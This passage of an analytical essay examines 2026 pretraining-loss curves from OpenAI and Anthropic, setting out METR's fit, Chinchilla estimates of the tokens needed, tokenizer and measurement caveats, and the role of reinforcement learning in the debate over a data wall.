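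In the table, the losses of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the latest model come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other losses, and the scores on Anthropic's internal capabilities index, come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The typical probability is e^(−loss).

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the right token | Capability index |
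|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | 137 |
| A model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | |

The evaluation organisation METR fitted two connected straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). At the earlier rate, going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years. Pachocki expects further new abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, which would take about half a year to reach from 0.76 at the recent rate.

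Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The big improvement began with GPT-5.3. The earlier results were consistent with a data wall, but the later improvement shows that pretraining had not reached its limit in 2025. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's perplexity figures as confirmation that pretraining had only become less fashionable than reinforcement learning.

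The fastest measured progress came in 2026, which also creates a problem for Musk's version of the argument. If developers had used up human knowledge in 2024, that didn't stop pretraining. If they hadn't, the wall that people thought they saw in 2024 and 2025 had some other cause.

A likely cause is that OpenAI didn't successfully train a much larger model during those years. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a backlog of unused computing power at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research, and the date matches the bend in METR's chart. If so, the recent rate is partly catch-up and should slow again. gw considers this the leading explanation, though not an established one, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

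### Why the loss figures leave the wall untested

OpenAI has not disclosed how much text it trained these models on, or how much of that text people wrote. The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of what ordinary scaling would have required. If a developer enlarges the model and the dataset together, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks roughly in proportion to compute to the power of −0.18. The size of that part depends on the lowest possible loss for this code, which nobody knows. The next table uses two possible values and starts from the 13 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for GPT-4.

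| Lowest possible loss | Removable loss, from GPT-4 to 0.76 | Compute needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.61 to 0.46 | 5 times as much | 28 trillion |
| 0.6 | 0.31 to 0.16 | 41 times as much | 80 trillion |

Both amounts are below the 100 trillion usable unique tokens on the indexed web. The estimate is crude, since the exponents come from web text, not code. But it shows that OpenAI could have lowered the loss this far by training on more human text, without any synthetic data. The figures refute the claim that pretraining has already hit a wall, but they don't show what will happen once a developer has trained on all the available human text. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Putting the number of unique human tokens there would be even more useful for studying the data wall.

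Testing on code further limits what the result shows. Developers can make more good synthetic data for code than for any other kind of text, because they can test code automatically. A company that had run out of novels and newspapers could therefore still improve its models quickly at predicting code. If the test code is recent, newer models also benefit from training on text about newer software libraries. If OpenAI's own models wrote some of the test code, later models may have been trained on code in a similar style. OpenAI has published no such series for ordinary prose.

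The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code, an equally good model's loss per token rises by about 5%, because each token carries more information. At GPT-4's level that would be 0.05, several times the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o in the table, so the change could explain part of the flat stretch. But a change in 2024 could not explain the steep fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

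A company could also manipulate the loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z, which makes its loss infinite. More realistically, a developer might train a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in hidden ones, which makes its loss hard to compare with that of an ordinary model. This matters mainly because Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based on the loss, and OpenAI had no such limit to evade when it made these measurements.

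### Anthropic's reply

Two weeks later Anthropic published its own curve. Kaplan shows the loss falling over time, as OpenAI's does. As oaoage explains, only the slopes are comparable because the two companies measure loss with different code. Still, two companies with separate datasets have now reported that their pretraining is improving.

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train. Even with nine times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, each would have needed at most 54 trillion tokens, far fewer than the usable web contains. Anthropic's curve, like OpenAI's, therefore shows progress before the stock of text runs out.

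Kaplan's main objection to using loss as a measure is that it ignores reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher on the capability index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models improved greatly during the years when their pretraining loss barely moved, and this required little new human text because the models learned from their own attempts at problems.

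It is disputed how long later training could keep improving models if pretraining stopped. Raschka sees pretraining as giving a model its knowledge and later training as teaching the model to use it. On that view, reinforcement learning would eventually run short of knowledge to draw on. Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that current base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find better ways to train its successors. An experiment could decide between these views by keeping one base model fixed and increasing reinforcement learning until the gains run out, but no company has published one.
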